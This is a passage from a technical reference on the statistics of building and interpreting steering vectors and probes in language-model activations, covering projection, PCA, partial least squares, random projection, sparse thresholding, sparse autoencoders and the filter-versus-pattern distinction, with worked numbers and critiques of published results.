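Suppose a researcher projects δ̂ onto k fixed directions. Let a be the share of ‖δ‖² that lies within them and b the share of the noise. The squared cosine between the projected estimate and the true δ follows from two quantities:

- The dot product of the projected estimate with δ is about a‖δ‖².
- The squared length of the projected estimate is about a‖δ‖² + b·2·tr(Σ)/n.

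Dividing the square of the first by ‖δ‖² times the second gives

cos² ≈ a² / (a + b·n₀/n)

where n₀ = 2·tr(Σ)/‖δ‖² is, as before, the number of examples per class at which signal and noise are equal. Without projection, a and b are both 1 and the formula is the familiar n/(n + n₀). Comparing the two shows that projection helps when

(a² − b)·n₀/n > a(1 − a)

Projection helps only if a² is larger than b and n is small enough. However much data there is, the cosine can't exceed √a.

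The table shows this comparison for the running example, where n₀ is 128. One projection keeps 80% of the signal and 30% of the noise, so a² is 0.64, which is greater than b. The other keeps 20% of the signal and 5% of the noise, so a² is 0.04, slightly less than b.

| Examples per class | No projection | a = 0.8, b = 0.3 | a = 0.2, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
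| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The projection that keeps 80% of the signal improves the estimate up to about 270 examples per class and worsens it beyond that. The other projection worsens the estimate at every sample size, but it would score better on a stability check. With 50 examples per class, it raises the expected cosine between split halves from 0.16 to 0.44, because both halves now lie in the same small subspace. The Spearman–Brown correction would then give a cosine of 0.78, which is correct for the part of δ inside the subspace. Multiplying this by √a (0.45 here) gives the cosine with δ itself.

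PCA is an awkward choice of projection under this rule. The noise in δ̂ has covariance 2Σ/n, so b is the share of the within-class variance that the kept directions hold. For any k, the top k components of Σ keep the most noise. If they explain 90% of the within-class variance, they must hold more than 95% of ‖δ‖² for the projection to help, and any gain will be small. If they explain 50%, they must hold more than 71%.

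Running PCA on both classes together makes it easier to keep the signal, but partly because the components are fitted to the same δ̂ that they are then used to project. With equal class sizes, the pooled covariance is the within-class covariance plus δ̂δ̂ᵀ/4, so the components tilt towards δ̂, including its noise, and b is larger than the within-class variances suggest. Computing the components from separate examples avoids this. Researchers can then estimate a by splitting the remaining examples in half, computing a mean difference from each half, and dividing the dot product of the two differences after projection by their dot product before it. The errors in the two differences are independent, so they add nothing to either dot product on average, but the ratio is unstable if the signal is weak.

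Discarding the top components and keeping the rest can be better. If the top components hold 40% of the noise and only 2% of ‖δ‖², removing them gives a = 0.98 and b = 0.6. The cosine at 50 examples per class then rises from 0.53 to 0.62, with a ceiling of 0.99. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) does this for emotions. It subtracts averages from the differences between paired activations, then removes the top components of the result, on the grounds that these mostly reflect the task in the prompt.

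Removing the first component doesn't always work. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) built steering vectors from prompts and answers and found that removing the first component of a set of paired differences from them reduced steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points. That component evidently held a useful part of the vector. A component's rank doesn't determine whether to keep it, so a and b are worth estimating for the dataset being used.

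### Small concepts and mixed components

A concept can be easy to read from the activations and still account for almost none of their variance. Suppose 300 of 4,096 axes have a variance of 20 and the rest have a variance of 1. The concept lies along one of the low-variance axes, with class means 4 units apart. A probe along that axis has an AUROC of 0.998. The concept adds 4 to the variance along its axis, which is 0.04% of the total variance of about 9,800, so the axis ranks 301st by variance. Keeping only the top 300 principal components would retain 61% of the variance and reduce the AUROC for this concept to 0.5.

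Variance is also a poor measure of how much a network relies on a feature. *Representation biases* (2025) trained a small network to output two independent features of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was a non-linear function. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the output layer used both in the same way. These percentages may not carry over to language models, which are far more complex, but the example shows that variance is not a general measure of importance.

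Principal components also need not correspond to single concepts, because they must be perpendicular even when the concepts' directions are not. Suppose two concepts vary independently, each with a variance of 10, along directions u₁ and u₂ with a cosine of 0.5. The first component lies along u₁ + u₂, with a variance of 15, and the second lies along u₁ − u₂, with a variance of 5. Neither component matches a concept's direction, and each concept contributes to the variance along both.

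The same happens with perpendicular directions if the concepts are correlated in the dataset. If formal texts tend to be long, and both properties have the same variance, even a correlation of 0.1 makes the components "formal and long" and "formal but short". These components would be stable with enough data, but they would reflect the choice of texts as much as the model, since a collection with a different correlation could give different ones.

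### Two-dimensional plots

Papers often plot activations along the top two principal components, with one colour per class, as evidence that a model represents a concept. Clear separation between the classes is fairly good evidence of a real difference, because PCA doesn't use the labels. With random labels on 100 points, the AUROC along any one component would be 0.5, give or take 0.06, so clear separation is very unlikely to arise by chance. It also shows that the difference is among the largest in that dataset.

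Separation between two classes in a projected plot doesn't show what the difference between them is. In a dataset where little varies except truth, truth may well dominate the plot, but so would any confound that accompanies the labels. The same concept may disappear from the plot when the texts are more varied, even though the model hasn't changed.

A plot in which the classes overlap is much weaker evidence. In the example with 300 stronger axes, the top two components would show no separation for a concept that a probe can classify almost perfectly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in small networks trained on one hard feature and one to four easy ones. The easy features always took up at least the first two components. t-SNE, a non-linear method designed to keep neighbouring points together, showed the hard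 feature clearly when there were few easy ones, but with four, its clusters would have been difficult to recognise without labels.

Plots whose axes depend on the labels need more caution. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, by Im and Li, plots activations with the steering vector as the horizontal axis. If the vector in such a plot was computed from the same points, noise widens the gap between the classes, just as it inflates d′ on training data. The plot is therefore informative only if it shows new examples.

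### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) chooses directions that vary with the label instead of those that vary most:

1. Compute the covariance of each coordinate with the label. For two classes, the resulting vector points along δ̂.
2. Score every example by its dot product with this vector.
3. Subtract from every coordinate the part that the score predicts.
4. Repeat on what remains, and predict the label from the k scores.

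The probe is the mean difference when k, the number of directions, is 1, and ordinary least squares when k is as large as the data allow. For two classes, ordinary least squares gives the Fisher discriminant when S is invertible. So k has a similar role to the ridge penalty λ.

PLS can't discard a concept merely because it has little variance, which helps explain why a handful of PLS directions did about as well as 100 principal components for the hallucination probes of Lee and colleagues. But the first PLS direction is δ̂, including all its noise, and the later directions tilt the probe away from δ by design. PLS therefore improves classification without improving the estimate of δ.

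*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses labels to look for k directions in which the activations of a target concept are large and those of other concepts are close to zero. It then projects the target concept's mean displacement onto these directions. This could reduce b a lot if the other concepts account for most of the noise. However, it also removes directions shared with other concepts, even if they are part of how the model represents the target concept.

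### First components and means of paired differences

With matched pairs, researchers can use either the mean of the pair differences or their first principal component as a steering vector. Im and Li proved that adding the mean difference brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This follows from the standard fact that a mean minimises squared error. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour will change in the desired way, so their experiments matter more.

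They steered a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model on seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth-seeking, and measured the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. These are averages over the seven:

| Steering vector | Steering towards the behaviour | Steering away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the pair differences | 71% | 23% |
| First component of the pair differences | 53% | 42% |
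| First component of all activations | 53% | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 56% | 33% |

The mean did best for every behaviour in both directions. On open-ended questions, where GPT-4 scored the answers, the mean did best for four behaviours and the classifier for three. The first component of the differences had almost no effect there.

Differences in vector length may explain part of the gap. Im and Li scaled both first components to a length of 1 and multiplied them by at most 3, but left the mean at its natural length. Direction was also a problem. In their plots for corrigibility, the tendency to accept correction, the positive and negative activations differ along a direction nearly perpendicular to the first component of the differences.

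If PCA first subtracts the mean pair difference, the first component shows only how the differences vary from pair to pair. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two versions of PCA. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, leaving plus and minus half the pair difference. These already average zero, so centering them does not remove the mean difference. The other version applies PCA to the differences themselves, and a standard PCA routine would then subtract their mean. Neither version determines the sign of the component, so *EasySteer* flips it if the positive examples score lower on average than the negative ones.

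The version that keeps the mean shift can find the right direction, but in the spiked model it never does better than the mean. With 50 unmatched pairs in the running example, its cosine with δ is 0.51, compared with 0.53 for the mean. If the true length were 4 instead of 8, the mean would have a cosine of 0.30, while the component would fall below the detection threshold and have a cosine of about zero.

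*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) projects the differences between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its base model onto the top k components, flips signs to make the projections non-negative, and averages them with weights that favour high variance. Flipping signs separately for each example would bias the result. If half the differences along a component are +3 and half are −3, that component contributes nothing to a mean difference, but it would contribute 3 after the flips.

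### Random projection

Random projection requires no data to choose the directions. It multiplies each activation by a k × d matrix of random numbers, so each new coordinate is a random weighted sum of all the old ones. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this can roughly preserve the distances between points. In a standard version, all squared distances among N points can stay within a factor of 1 ± η if

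k ≥ 4·ln N / (η²/2 − η³/3)

The bound doesn't depend on d. For the 1,116 city statements, it gives 337 dimensions for an error of 50%, 1,620 for 20% and about 6,000 for 10%. The activations have only 4,096 dimensions, so the guarantee is useless for an error of 10%.

Preserving distances doesn't reduce sampling noise. A random projection from d to k dimensions keeps, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, whether it is signal or noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio of a mean difference stays the same. In the running example with 50 examples per class, projecting to 1,024 dimensions leaves a cosine of 0.53 between the projected estimate and the projected truth.

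The other measures get worse. When we map the projected estimate back to 4,096 dimensions and compare it with δ, a and b are both one quarter and the cosine halves to about 0.26. The mean-difference classifier's accuracy falls from 98% to 86%, because the class means move closer together while the variance in each remaining dimension stays the same. Because the projection mixes the original coordinates, the new ones have no meaning on their own, and one huge outlier coordinate in the activations would affect all of them.

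Random projection is more useful when a method needs an invertible covariance matrix. With 4,096 examples in 4,096 dimensions of equal variance and Δ = 4, the Fisher discriminant's error rate is close to 50%. Projecting at random to 2,048 dimensions first would lower it to about 19%. The mean difference without any projection would have an error rate of 3.7%.

### HiDRA

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, use random projection in the opposite direction. Their method, HiDRA, maps activations into more dimensions, 8,192 or 16,384, in four steps:

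1. Multiply the activation by a random matrix A with more rows than columns.
2. Apply a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope s, such as 0.7.
3. Add a mean difference computed in this larger space.
4. Undo the leaky ReLU, and map the result back with the pseudo-inverse of A.

Adding dimensions does not by itself change the steering step. If s were 1, the leaky ReLU would change nothing, the lifted mean difference would be Aδ̂, and mapping back would give the ordinary steering step. With a smaller s, the mean of a lifted coordinate also depends on how widely the activations spread, so two classes with the same mean but different variances have different means after the lift. The lifted mean difference can therefore capture a distinction that δ̂ misses.

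Pham and colleagues prove a lower bound on this additional signal, assuming Gaussian features. The bound grows with the difference in variance between the classes but subtracts a term for the ordinary mean difference, so it is informative only when the variances differ enough relative to the difference in means. HiDRA also does not address sampling noise, because the lifted means come from the same few examples.

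In the truthfulness tests, HiDRA scored 1.6 to 3.7 points higher than ordinary mean-difference steering on a combined measure of truth and informativeness, with each method measured at its best steering strength. These differences are small given that the tests used only 81 questions, some to build the vectors and the rest for evaluation. The reported error ranges include variation between repeated runs of HiDRA but not variation from the choice of questions.

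The multiple-choice results are stronger for suppression. On six behaviours in Gemma-2-9B-IT, with 50 test questions each, HiDRA suppressed every behaviour more than ordinary steering did, lowering the average probability of the matching answer to 0.14, compared with 0.23. When promoting the behaviours, HiDRA did better on five of the six but much worse on short-sightedness, so both methods averaged 0.62. The experiment used only two strengths for suppression and two for promotion, so some of the difference may reflect how far each method moves the activations at a given strength.

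### Choosing the number of components

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, but this ignores noise. Bandeira and colleagues describe an alternative that counts the eigenvalues above the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of eigenvalues that pure noise would produce. They call this too simplistic for many real datasets, where the noise may differ between directions or not be Gaussian.

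The count can be badly wrong when the noise variance differs between axes. Suppose the noise variance is 1 on half of 4,096 axes and 19 on the other half, and there are 40,960 examples. If the noise level is set to the average variance of 10, the edge is 17.3, and the rule would count more than a thousand components as signal even though no single axis stands out.

The other alternative is permutation, in which researchers shuffle each coordinate's values separately across examples. This destroys the correlations but preserves each coordinate's variance. Researchers then keep the components whose variance exceeds the largest component variance in the shuffled data. This handles unequal noise if the differences are between individual coordinates.

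Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used shuffled data to choose how many dimensions to keep when studying arithmetic in language models. They gave three models problems such as 23 × 17 and recorded the 4,096-dimensional activation at the equals sign. For each concept, such as the last digit of the answer, they averaged the activations for each value and ran PCA on the averages, giving more weight to values with more problems. They then shuffled the concept's values among the problems 1,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. Starting with the largest component, they kept each one whose variance exceeded the 99th percentile for shuffled components of the same rank, and stopped at the first that did not.

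In the unprocessed activations, 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept had at least one component that passed. Those combinations had a median of nine passing components and a maximum of 199. Ten digits can produce at most nine, because ten averages around a common centre span only nine dimensions.

Shuffling the concept's values leaves the activations and their unequal variances unchanged, so this test suits real activations better than a theoretical edge does. Kumar and colleagues used the Marchenko–Pastur edge only to check what remained outside the kept components. For addition, the largest remaining eigenvalue averaged six to eight times the edge. They take this as evidence of further structure, but it could also reflect the unequal variances found in most activations. For multiplication, they had fewer examples than dimensions and drew no conclusion from the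 edge.

A component, like a mean difference, can pass the permutation test and still point in the wrong direction. More components tend to pass as the sample grows, because weaker differences become detectable, so the count of nine isn't a fixed property of the model. The components also may not be specific to one concept. Between 78% and 91% of pairs of concepts had subspaces that aligned more closely than expected by chance, partly because many of the quantities are functions of the same digits.

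## Sparse features and sparse autoencoders

Like projection, sparse methods set part of an estimated vector to zero. They assume a concept affects only a few coordinates and use the labelled examples to find which ones. Any calculation without a named source was done for this reference.

### What sparsity can gain

Suppose only s of the d coordinates of the true mean difference δ are nonzero. If we knew which ones, we would have only s numbers to estimate, and the squared error would be proportional to s/n. Having to find them adds surprisingly little. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives the best achievable squared error in the worst case as, up to a constant,

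(σ²·s/n) · log(e·d/s)

where σ² is the noise variance of one coordinate and e is about 2.718. The error therefore grows roughly with s·log(d)/n instead of d/n. The logarithm appears because real differences have to stand out from the largest of d noise values, which grows only like √(2 log d).

Soft thresholding is a simple way to use sparsity:

1. Choose a threshold t.
2. Set every coordinate of δ̂ between −t and t to zero.
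3. Move each remaining coordinate towards zero by t.

Hard thresholding skips step 3. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimaxity and higher-order asymptotics* (2022) gives a threshold of √(2 log(d/s)) times the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, which makes both versions nearly optimal in the worst case when s is a small share of d.

In the running example (d = 4,096, a true length of 8 and 50 examples per class), each coordinate of δ̂ has noise of about 0.2. The table applies a threshold of 0.58, the right one for s = 64, to two mean differences of the same length.

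| True mean difference | Cosine, no threshold | Soft threshold | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 coordinates of size 1, the rest zero | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| All 4,096 coordinates of size 0.125 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In the sparse case, soft thresholding improves the estimated direction as much as increasing the sample from 50 to about 570 examples per class. In the other case, every true value is smaller than the noise, so most of what passes the threshold is noise. The classifier built from δ̂ is 98% accurate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show whether thresholding will help.

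The L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each coordinate, gives the same result as soft thresholding. For coordinate j, it chooses the x that minimises

½(x − δ̂ⱼ)² + t·|x|

For positive x, the slope of this expression is x − δ̂ⱼ + t, which is zero at x = δ̂ⱼ − t. That solution is positive only if δ̂ⱼ is larger than t. The case of negative x is symmetric, and when δ̂ⱼ lies between −t and t, the minimum is at zero. A ridge penalty of ½λx² would instead give δ̂ⱼ/(1 + λ), which shrinks every coordinate by the same factor without setting any to zero. In logistic regression the weights affect one another, so there is no such formula, but an L1 penalty still sets many of them to exactly zero.

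### Noise accumulation

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, showed how much a classifier can lose by using every feature. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, there are n examples per class, and a nearest-mean classifier uses m features. If S is the sum of the squared true differences over those features, the error rate is about

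1 − Φ( S / (2·√(S + 2m/n)) )

Each useful feature adds to S, but every feature adds 2/n to the noise term. Including a feature on which the classes differ only slightly can therefore increase the error. With all p features, the worst-case error rate approaches 50% unless S grows at least as fast as √(p/n).

In their main simulation, only about 90 of 4,500 features differed between the classes, many of them weakly, and there were 30 training examples per class. Using all the features gave an error rate of 25.2%. Ranking the features by t-statistic (the estimated difference divided by its standard error) and keeping the number that worked best lowered it to 1.3%. Ranking by the true differences, which are unknown in practice, gave 0.2%. When an automatic rule chose how many features to keep, it kept about 30 on average, and the error rate was 1.5%.

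Fan and Fan compared their method with nearest shrunken centroids, which applies soft thresholding to class means. *Improved shrunken centroid classifiers for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* explains that, before thresholding, this method subtracts the overall mean from each class mean and divides the difference by a measure of its noise. The division matters for activations because, without it, a huge outlier coordinate could pass a fixed threshold on noise alone. In Fan and Fan's simulation, nearest shrunken centroids had an error rate of 2.2%, and the number of features it kept varied widely between repetitions.

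Fan and Fan also proved that t-statistics select exactly the right features as the sample grows, even when p grows much faster than n. The proof assumes that the useless features have a true difference of exactly zero and that the useful ones are not too weak. Activations probably don't satisfy these assumptions, since a concept can shift thousands of coordinates slightly.

### Good predictions from unstable selections

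When features are correlated, a sparse method can select different coordinates from sample to sample and still predict almost as well. Suppose two coordinates have unit variance and a within-class correlation of 0.95, and the class means differ by 1 on one and 0.95 on the other. With 50 examples per class, the weaker coordinate would show the larger difference about 21% of the time. Choosing it would barely affect prediction, since its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the stronger one. Using both would also gain almost nothing, so a sparse method tends to keep one and drop the other. A coordinate with zero weight can therefore still be related to the concept.

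Lee and colleagues found this pattern in their hallucination probes. They ranked the coordinates of the activation, which they call neurons, by their weights in an L1-penalised logistic regression, then trained a ridge probe on the top ones. The average AUROC was 0.896 with 50 neurons, 0.933 with 200 (about 5% of the total), and 0.950 with all neurons.

But only four of the top 20 neurons were the same in all five cross-validation folds, although any two training sets shared three quarters of their examples. Five random sets of 20 would almost never have even one neuron in common, so the ranking isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't identify a fixed group of "hallucination neurons".

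The figure of 98% is also less selective than it sounds, because a probe on 100 randomly chosen neurons had an AUROC of 0.840, slightly above the 0.834 of the mean difference over all dimensions. The signal is evidently spread over a large share of the coordinates, so they are a poor choice for a sparse method. The same direction might still be sparse in a different set of coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoders

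A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such coordinates from unlabelled activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe its two steps:

- The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc). The function σ sets most of them to zero.
- The decoder reconstructs the activation as ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

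Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns form a dictionary. A feature is one column and its entry in z, which gives the feature's strength in a given activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖², often with an L1 penalty on z. TopK autoencoders don't need the penalty because they keep only the k largest entries of z.

If a model stores concepts in superposition, the hope is that each feature recovers one of them. A mean difference might then need only a few features. Writing e for the reconstruction error h − ĥ, we can split any mean difference exactly:

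δ̂ = W_dec·Δz + Δe

Here Δz is the difference between the classes' average feature strengths and Δe is the difference between their average errors. The bias b_dec cancels. Sparse methods can threshold Δz instead of δ̂.

The larger number of coordinates is a minor problem, and it matters far less than whether the concept is sparse in the dictionary. One dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, 32 times the width of the model, but for s = 64 this raises the factor log(e·d/s) only from 5.2 to 8.6.

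### Denoising concept vectors

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used existing autoencoders for this purpose:

1. Encode the activations of positive and negative examples.
2. Average the feature strengths in each class, and select the k features whose averages differ most.
3. Set all other features to zero and decode.
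4. Add back each example's original reconstruction error.
5. Compute a mean difference or train a linear probe on the resulting activations.

They built vectors for six behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, from 290 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions each. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B on 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and the success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the behaviour. These are averages over the six behaviours, calculated from their results:

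| Features kept | Mean difference | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| Best of the four for each behaviour | 25.7% | 18.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that denoising improves both the mean difference and the linear probe, but they compare the best k for each behaviour with a single undenoised vector. Picking the best of four noisy results would produce an apparent gain even if denoising did nothing. With the same k for every behaviour, the mean difference gains at most 3.7 percentage points, and the linear probe gets worse at every k. A single prompt changes the result for one behaviour by two points, so many of the individual differences could be chance. In Gemma-2-2B, denoising with 50 features raised the mean difference's average across three behaviours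 from 10.7% to 16%, but using 10, 25 or 100 features had almost no effect.

Sampling noise may also not have been the main problem in these vectors. If they converge as quickly as those in Braun's thesis, 290 pairs give a cosine of about 0.95 with the true mean difference. Any real gain would then come mostly from removing consistent but irrelevant differences between the classes. Step 4 also adds back the reconstruction error, so all the noise in Δe stays in the vector.

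### Reconstruction error

Leaving out the error would be risky because it may contain part of the concept. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, on GPT-2, the autoencoders had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and explained 89% of the variance. In the running example, the difference between the classes contributes 0.4% of the total variance. The unexplained 11% is more than 25 times as large, so an autoencoder could miss the concept entirely and still have a good reconstruction score.

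Researchers can measure this loss for their own concept with the split-half method used for projections. They split the examples into two halves, take the dot product of Δe from one half with δ̂ from the other, and divide it by the dot product of the δ̂ estimates from the two halves. The result estimates the share of δ that the autoencoder misses.

### Different seeds, different features

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across random seeds.

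Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if some feature in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Type of autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
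|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. More data helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after ten billion training tokens. The definition of stability is fairly loose, since two features with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart.

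The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions.

The unstable features spanned closely matching subspaces in different runs, so they weren't random. In a synthetic test, the researchers generated data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of those directions in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the ones in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, so the starting weights determine which set the autoencoder learns. The test suggests that the unstable features arise in the same way.

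This kind of instability may do little harm to a denoised concept vector, because two dictionaries can reconstruct nearly the same vector from different features. It matters much more when someone reads the list of selected features as an account of the concept. Plausible descriptions of the features don't solve this problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly.

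### Comparisons with simpler methods

In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, simple baselines outperformed autoencoder features. Later work suggests that the choice of features was a large part of the problem. *From Input to Output* (2026) selected features by both what activates them and how they change the model's output. This raised the steering score by 23% over using all the features, though from a low base of 0.14 on a scale up to 2.

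Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and label the features. Their autoencoder features then performed almost as well as the reference method, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. This is arguably a fairer test of the dictionary, since a mean difference also requires labelled data. But it gives up one of the main advantages of autoencoders, that they can find features without labels.

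Results for reading concepts are less favourable. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes the usual autoencoder probe as a linear probe trained only on the features whose averages differ most between the classes. If concepts are sparse in the dictionary, this should help most when data are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, as well as unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Adding autoencoder probes to the methods a researcher could choose from gave no average improvement in any of these settings.

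*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduced the gap on artificial data with known features. Logistic regression had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The logistic regression used two million labelled activations, so the result shows what the autoencoders miss but not how the methods compare on small samples.

Good probing scores also aren't strong evidence that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that probing accuracy remained high even when core parts of the autoencoder kept their random starting values. Among tens of thousands of random features, some will align with a given concept, much as 100 random neurons gave a fairly good hallucination probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that a version of this probing test was the most reliable of the common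 metrics, but that even this test distinguished poorly between variants of the same type of autoencoder.

Autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. A mean difference requires them to name a concept and collect examples of it, and it doesn't show what else the vector contains. Seed dependence may also be partly fixable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new autoencoder from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as the original.

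### Splitting a mean difference into parts

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* uses an autoencoder with only 16 features to find out what a mean difference contains. The researchers trained it on the differences between paired activations instead of the activations themselves. The decoder had no bias, so the autoencoder reconstructed each difference as a sum of positive multiples of its active features' vectors, about four at a time. When they passed the rescaled mean difference through the autoencoder, the output had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the input.

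They tested two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two layers each. One dataset compared answers to medical research questions with general answers, and the other compared unsafe answers with safe ones. They steered with each of the 16 vectors, had a language model describe the effect, and kept the vectors with clear, relevant and distinct descriptions, which left between two and seven in each case. At one layer of Qwen, the medical vector split into cell signalling, medical treatment, references to research studies, and diseases.

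A language model named the main concept that steering added to each of 128 answers, and consistency was measured as the similarity between these names. On the medical data, the mean difference scored between 0.14 and 0.21, while the separate vectors averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. Across both datasets, the separate vectors scored higher on average in seven of eight cases.

Some of this improvement comes from the filtering, which favours vectors with consistent effects. When the researchers applied the same filter to 16 randomly chosen pair differences, those that passed also beat the mean difference in five of the seven cases where at least one passed. But only 13 pair differences passed in total, compared with 36 vectors from the autoencoder.

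Taking the top 16 singular vectors of the pair differences, which is similar to PCA without centring, scored higher than the autoencoder in five of eight cases, although the vectors represented different concepts. The autoencoder had a clearer advantage with a larger dictionary, which was tested in only one case. Going from 16 to 128 features increased its number of surviving vectors from 7 to 33 and made them more specific, while the number of surviving singular vectors rose only from 7 to 11.

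The researchers repeated the analysis with one other random seed. Similar themes appeared, including signalling, disease, treatment and research on the medical data, but the number of surviving vectors rose from 36 to 43, and some themes split differently. They compared the vectors' descriptions, not the cosines between them, so two vectors that both match "medical disease" could still point in quite different directions. They don't claim to have found the only correct way to split the mean difference. Matching the vectors by cosine across several seeds would show which ones recur, and comparing the subspaces they span would show whether the rest are different descriptions of the same differences.

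## What a stable direction can be taken to mean

With enough data, almost any of these vectors becomes stable, but stability doesn't show what the vector describes. A mean difference and a Fisher discriminant can both be stable and point 60 degrees apart. Worked numbers without a named source were calculated for this reference.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why the weights can't be read that way. They distinguish two kinds of vector:

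- A **filter** extracts a signal. Its dot product with the data gives an estimate of the signal.
- A **pattern** shows how the signal appears in the data, meaning how much each coordinate changes when the signal increases.

A surgeon deciding which tissue to spare needs a pattern, such as a mean difference, while someone building a brain-computer interface needs an accurate filter, such as a linear probe.

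In their simplest example, the first coordinate is x₁ = s + d, where s is the signal and d is a distractor such as a heartbeat. The second coordinate is x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first gives s exactly, so the perfect filter is (1, −1). But the pattern is (1, 0), because a change in s changes only x₁. The filter gives both coordinates weights of equal size, although the second contains no signal.

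Their next example has two classes with means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so δ = (3, 0). Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 1.02, the second has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it is useless for telling them apart. The Fisher discriminant is

w = Σ⁻¹δ = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3)/0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

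which points along (1, 2). It gives the useless coordinate twice the weight of the useful one. The noise in the two coordinates tends to have opposite signs, so adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels some of it. The variance within each class falls from 1.02 to 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42, while the gap between the class means stays at 3. Accuracy rises from 93% to 99%.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* calls a coordinate like x₂ a suppressor variable.

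That 2023 paper uses a model of this kind to analyse popular methods for explaining a classifier's decisions. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that the weight on the suppressor carries over into the importance scores, so these methods mark the suppressor as important even though that coordinate has no class information.

### From a filter back to a pattern

Haufe and colleagues proved that multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives the filter's pattern, up to a scale factor. Each entry of the result is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example, the multiplication turns the filter (1, 2) into (2.67, 0), which correctly shows that only the first coordinate differs between the classes.

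For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is always the mean difference. Let π be the share of positive examples. The covariance of all the activations, Σₕ, combines the scatter within the classes with the gap between them:

Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)·δδᵀ

Multiplying by w = Σ⁻¹δ gives

Σₕw = δ + π(1 − π)·δ·(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = [1 + π(1 − π)·Δ²]·δ

where Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the squared separation between the classes. The bracket is a positive number, so the pattern points exactly along δ.

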